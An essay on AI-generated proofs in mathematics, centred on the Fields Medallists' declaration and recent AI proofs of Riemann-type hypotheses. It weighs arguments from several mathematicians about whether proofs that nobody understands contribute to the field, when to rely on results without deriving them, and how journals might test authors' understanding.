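Twenty-five Fields Medallists published a declaration, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026), on 11 September. They call solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding, and say that AI companies treat open problems as a benchmark and have goals severely misaligned with those of mathematicians. By 16 September more than 7,200 people had signed it, according to one of the *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026) published by Proofs and Prompts. Tim Gowers, another Fields Medallist, published his reasons for not signing.

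The argument depends on how people used to solve famous problems. If good mathematicians had failed to solve a problem for decades, whoever solved it had almost certainly found a new idea. Others then studied the idea in talks and discussions, simplified it, and eventually put it in a textbook students could read. So mathematicians could use solved problems to measure how much better they understood a subject. This measure fails if an AI can solve a problem without anyone learning the idea. The ALEKS tests that students took at home stopped being a good measure in much the same way.

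The quasi-Riemann hypothesis, which was among OpenAI's October results, gives the medallists some support. It is weaker than the Riemann hypothesis, which says that the real parts of the nontrivial zeros all equal ½, because it says only that they all stay below some fixed number less than 1. Mathematicians had long expected a proof to need new concepts. According to Quanta Magazine, the proof needed none, and the number theorist Alexander Dunn called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas". A solution to a famous problem is therefore no longer a sure sign of a new concept. But there was still something to understand, because nobody had noticed that the old ideas fitted together in this way.

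Some mathematicians find the medallists' argument a little convenient. András Juhász, a professor at Oxford, observes in Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026) that most mathematicians seemed to value problem solving above theory building until AI overtook them at solving problems in some areas. The view that problems are just proxies for developing theories began to circulate only then. The timing is suspicious, but the idea is older. Thurston argued in 1994 that the aim of mathematics was human understanding, and Idrissi cites this to show that nobody is inventing "a consolation prize for humans".

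M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher in Munich, agrees that mathematics is about understanding but thinks the medallists don't criticize their own institutions enough. Departments count papers, journals compete for results, and young mathematicians hear "publish or perish" before their careers begin. Proofs and Prompts argues that it would be strange to build institutions that reward output and then blame machines for producing it efficiently. The criticism is fair, but it doesn't show that the medallists are wrong about proxies. If anything, it shows that mathematicians relied on the proxy long before AI companies did.

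The medallists also predict that producing true statements ever faster could "destroy fertile ground". They say that ideas conceived by an AI would never become fully alive unless willing mathematicians developed them and worked them into the rest of mathematics. So far, the most famous results have had plenty of willing mathematicians. Hadari and Koberda report that people responded to the October release almost instinctively, by starting seminars and writing their own expositions. On 1 December hundreds of mathematicians crowded into a lecture theatre in Cambridge to hear Jack Thorne talk about the Riemann proof, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026). The response to these results doesn't tell us much about the other manuscripts. A theorem of middling interest that might have had three careful readers in a normal year may have none if it comes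 out on the same day as hundreds of others.

### A proof that nobody understands

James Owen Weatherall and Jesse Wolfson take a stronger position in *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof*. They say that merely generating correct proofs is not a contribution to mathematics. To be valuable, a proof must both establish something that interests mathematicians and help them understand the structures they study. A proof that no human can understand fails the second condition, however important the theorem.

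Weatherall and Wolfson build on a thought experiment by Yehuda Rav, who imagined an oracle that could tell you whether any mathematical statement is true. Rav thought this would ruin mathematics, because people invent methods and concepts while looking for proofs, and with an oracle they would stop looking. Weatherall and Wolfson likewise think the value of a proof lies in what mathematicians do to produce it, such as framing definitions, making conjectures and checking each other's work, and much less in the finished text. It follows from this view that an AI's proof is worth something to mathematics only to the extent that people do something with it.

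One of their best examples is Henri Poincaré's false claim that any three-dimensional space that matches the sphere in certain simple respects must be a sphere. He later found a space that matches the sphere in those respects but isn't one. His mistake led him to the Poincaré conjecture, and work on that conjecture and its generalizations was behind several Fields Medals, so an incorrect argument can be worth more than many correct ones.

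But this example also supports the case for AI proofs. If Poincaré's false claim was valuable because of the work it led to, then a correct proof that nobody yet understands can become valuable in the same way. The Riemann proof may have contributed very little understanding when it was released, and more as people explained each part.

It was also immediately useful, in a way that didn't depend on understanding it. In 1976 Gary Miller described a test for whether a number is prime. You run the same quick check on it with one small number after another, and if it isn't prime, one of the checks will eventually show that. To know when you can stop, you have to assume a generalized form of the Riemann hypothesis. Eric Bach later showed that, on this assumption, it is enough to try every number up to 2(ln n)², where n is the number you are testing and ln is the natural logarithm. For a 300-digit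 number, that means fewer than 955,000 checks.

Alpöge's proof also covers the generalized form of the hypothesis, as Rubinstein explains. Before November, a number that passed all the checks was known to be prime only if the hypothesis was true. The proof removed that condition, and nobody had to understand 17 million lines of code to benefit. The practical gain is small, because another efficient test that doesn't need the hypothesis has existed since 2002. But many other theorems assume the Riemann hypothesis, and they now hold without that assumption.

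Weatherall and Wolfson concede that knowing only that a statement is true can help to prove other theorems. That concession therefore matters more than they suggest, and it is hard to reconcile with their claim that a proof nobody understands doesn't contribute. Still, their view explains why such knowledge is so useful in Miller's case. People already understood why the test works if the hypothesis is true, so they only needed to know that it is. An oracle's "yes" about a statement that nobody had connected to anything else would be worth much less.

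### The cancer cure

Juhász thinks that some critics of AI have forgotten what research is for. These critics want to keep certain problems away from AI, or to ban AI-assisted mathematics altogether, so that humans can go on discovering things slowly. On his view, they are like cancer researchers who could use AI to find a cure within weeks but say that what really matters is running experiments and the deep understanding they gain from them. He holds that mathematics should likewise aim to advance public knowledge, not to give researchers a rewarding journey.

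Juhász then argues that if solving these problems has value for the public, keeping AI away from them goes against the public good, and if it has none, it is hard to say why mathematicians should work on them at all.

The comparison holds for results that people can use without knowing the reasons behind them. A patient gets better whether or not anyone knows how the drug works, and a programmer can rely on Miller's test without knowing why the hypothesis is true. The comparison also shows that researchers' enjoyment of the search is a poor reason to withhold something other people need.

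Some results are useful only to people who understand them. Juhász mentions that several branches of mathematics, including the study of differential equations, have helped research on detecting and treating cancer. But someone who models tumour growth needs methods they can adapt to their own equations, and knowing only that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations can blow up doesn't help them much.

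Delay also does less harm in mathematics. If a cure for cancer arrives ten years late, millions of people die who could have lived. The Riemann hypothesis had been open for more than 160 years, and another ten would have mattered little by comparison. The dilemma also leaves out a third possibility, that a problem benefits the public mainly through the methods people invent and the skills they learn while working on it. An AI that solves the problem doesn't provide these benefits, or at least not automatically.

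If a cure worked for unknown reasons, doctors would prescribe it at once, but they would also want to know how it worked, so that they could predict which patients it wouldn't help and look for a better drug. The comparison with medicine is a good argument for accepting the AI's result, but it isn't a reason to stop trying to understand it.

Juhász doesn't deny this. The essay's claim is about AI proofs that people can read, because other mathematicians can then study them and generalize their techniques. The quasi-Riemann proof is an example. OpenAI announced it on 6 October, and by 19 October Quanta Magazine had reported that number theorists had unpacked it. The people working to understand it included Dunn and Maksym Radziwiłł, whose techniques it partly relied on. So Juhász is right that people can learn from an AI's proof without having found it. But they learned quickly because some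 of them had spent years developing the methods it used. If AI had solved the earlier problems too, fewer people might have been able to read the proof.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared four weeks after Juhász's essay, and at first it didn't meet the essay's condition because it came without a readable account. When the Lean and Mathlib communities announced the certification, they said they looked forward to work that would help explain the proof's new ideas.

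The medallists and Juhász disagree less than their tone suggests. Juhász objects to excluding AI, but the declaration doesn't call for that, and the medallists accept that AI could speed up genuine understanding. They complain that companies rush to announce results before anyone has written them up properly, isolated the new methods or cited earlier work, and cancer researchers would complain about that too.

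### True but not finished

Idrissi, a pure mathematician in Paris, takes a middle view that knowing a statement is true has value, "sometimes enormous", whether or not the proof is illuminating.

Idrissi imagines an AI settling a question about configuration spaces, which record all the ways of placing several points so that no two coincide. The answer would be interesting. But if the proof checked a huge number of separate cases, or used a construction Idrissi didn't understand, the work wouldn't be "done" yet, even though everyone would know the result was true.

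This explains why people can be both impressed by the Riemann proof and dissatisfied with it. It also fits the older case of the four-colour theorem, which mathematicians have relied on since 1976 while still wishing for a proof that shows why four colours are enough. Idrissi doesn't rank all proofs from good to bad, because a long, ugly proof and a short, conceptual one can serve different purposes.

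When there are many results, people still have to find the useful ones, connect them to each other and turn them into a theory. Idrissi warns that this won't happen simply because the results exist. People need time and recognition to do it. AI can help with this work too. Rubinstein's guide to the Riemann proof, for example, was written with three AI tools. Idrissi is unimpressed by how AI models explain mathematics and has seen little evidence that they can build theories, but Juhász expects that this might soon change. Even if an AI explained a result perfectly, the work would be unfinished in Idrissi's sense until a person had read the explanation and seen why the result was true.

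None of this requires the person to have derived the result. Idrissi is happy for an AI to suggest the key idea of a proof, and sees no good reason to bar it from proving the main theorem if it is allowed to prove a minor lemma.

### Relying on results you didn't derive

Nobody derives most of what they rely on. Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician and AI researcher at Google DeepMind, points out in Proofs and Prompts that mathematicians routinely use theorems they haven't fully understood. The proof that classifies the finite simple groups runs to thousands of pages, more than any one person can fully absorb. Nguyen argues that expertise is selective, so building on machine-made proofs that a computer has verified adds to mathematicians' tools. Finding longitude was once a great scientific problem, and today GPS does it for people with no expertise.

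De Toffoli and Duede agree that mathematicians have to trust one another, but think that proof has a special status because, in principle, anyone can check a proof without trusting anybody. They argue that this is possible only if people can grasp the proof and share it with each other.

This isn't a very strong argument about certainty. Anyone with a suitable computer can check the Riemann proof, but few mathematicians will ever check the classification of the finite simple groups, and the ordinary proofs they do check often contain gaps and small mistakes, as De Toffoli and Duede themselves say.

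The difference matters more when someone wants to change the result. Alpöge's proof covers the zeta function and related functions called Dirichlet L-functions. Suppose a number theorist needs the same statement for the functions attached to elliptic curves. If a colleague had written the proof, she could ask which steps use special features of the Dirichlet functions and whether those steps could be replaced. If nobody understands the proof, she can use the theorem only as stated. She could ask an AI to extend the theorem, and it might succeed, but if the AI failed, she would have little idea whether to keep trying.

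Dividing up intellectual work therefore goes best when somebody can answer questions about each result. For example, GPS users don't understand the system, but its engineers do, and many of them learned how it works from books and colleagues rather than by inventing it. Similarly, a reader who mastered the Riemann proof could answer the number theorist's question as well as someone who had found the proof.

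### What to work out for yourself

Since nobody can work out everything, it makes sense to ask what you would gain from working out a particular result.

You may need to judge what an AI tells you, and spotting a mistake in a polished AI argument takes expertise, as Idrissi says. Better models won't remove the need for that expertise. A system that has been reliable so far may behave differently after an update or on a new subject, so somebody has to keep auditing it. Attempting problems seems to be good preparation for this, since Kapur's pupils were better at judging faulty measures if they had first tried to invent their own. This is a reason to work things out yourself in the field where you will have to judge results, but not in every field whose results you use.

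You might also want to acquire a skill or keep one. The medallists say they often give students problems mainly to develop their skills. An AI's solution doesn't prevent this if the student doesn't look at it, just as students can still learn from exercises whose answers are in the back of a textbook. The AI's solution matters a great deal if the student needs a new result for a thesis, but even then the student loses the credit for solving the problem, not the practice. Universities could give credit for explaining a result well, though this would make students harder to compare.

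You might also derive a result because you enjoy it. Idrissi counts the pleasure of figuring things out among the things that matter in mathematics, and Juhász thinks people can go on valuing human proofs as they value handmade goods. Enjoyment is a good reason to spend a weekend on the odd numbers or the dominoes, but a weaker reason for the public to pay for such work. Hadari and Koberda offer a reason that doesn't depend on enjoyment. They think each generation should keep human mathematical traditions going and leave the next one opportunities to take part, even if mathematics could progress without people.

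If none of these reasons applies, deriving the result has little benefit. A programmer who needs a list of large primes can take the Riemann hypothesis on trust and use the time for something else.

People may not choose so sensibly, though. *Please, Understand* raises the worry that easy, shallow answers reduce the will to go deeper. Someone who hears a three-sentence summary of the Riemann proof may have the illusion of understanding that Rozenblit and Keil described, and stop there. But the evidence that people give up sooner after an AI has been answering for them is weak. The crowd in Cambridge had heard that the hypothesis was proved and wanted to know more. A mathematician is more likely to settle for a shallow answer about a minor lemma, which nobody lectures on and which might have turned out to matter.

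### Asking authors to explain

Journals and universities used to treat a paper as evidence that its author understood the work. Hadari and Koberda write that one of them was asked for a quick opinion on a paper by a prominent author and came to suspect that an AI had written all of it. The author had disclosed some help from AI, and the reader didn't feel deceived, but found the paper uncanny. Hadari and Koberda ask why a paper's origin should matter if a person could have written the same one word for word. The theorems and proofs would be worth the same, but the reader could conclude less about the author, because even a sophisticated explanation no longer shows that the person who submitted it understands it.

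One response is to test whether the author understands the result, regardless of where the ideas came from. In advice summarised by Idrissi, the MIT mathematician Pavel Etingof tells young mathematicians to use AI tools, but also to keep up with the mathematics, understand what they are using and be able to explain it. Under this advice, getting a proof from an AI and mastering it is acceptable, but putting your name to a proof you can't explain is wrong, even if a human colleague found it.

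STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, requires authors to submit a video for its 2027 meeting in which one of them explains the paper. This is a sensible change, because being able to explain a result is one of the abilities by which we recognise understanding. But an author could fairly easily pass this test without much understanding, by having an AI write the script and then reading it out or memorising it, as students do with proofs before an exam.

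Questions are harder to prepare for. A reviewer could ask which step would fail without a certain assumption, or what happens in a case the paper leaves out, and give the author ten minutes to answer. This would take reviewers far more time than watching a video, so a large conference might do it only for papers it was about to accept. It would be easier for a thesis committee, which already meets with the student.
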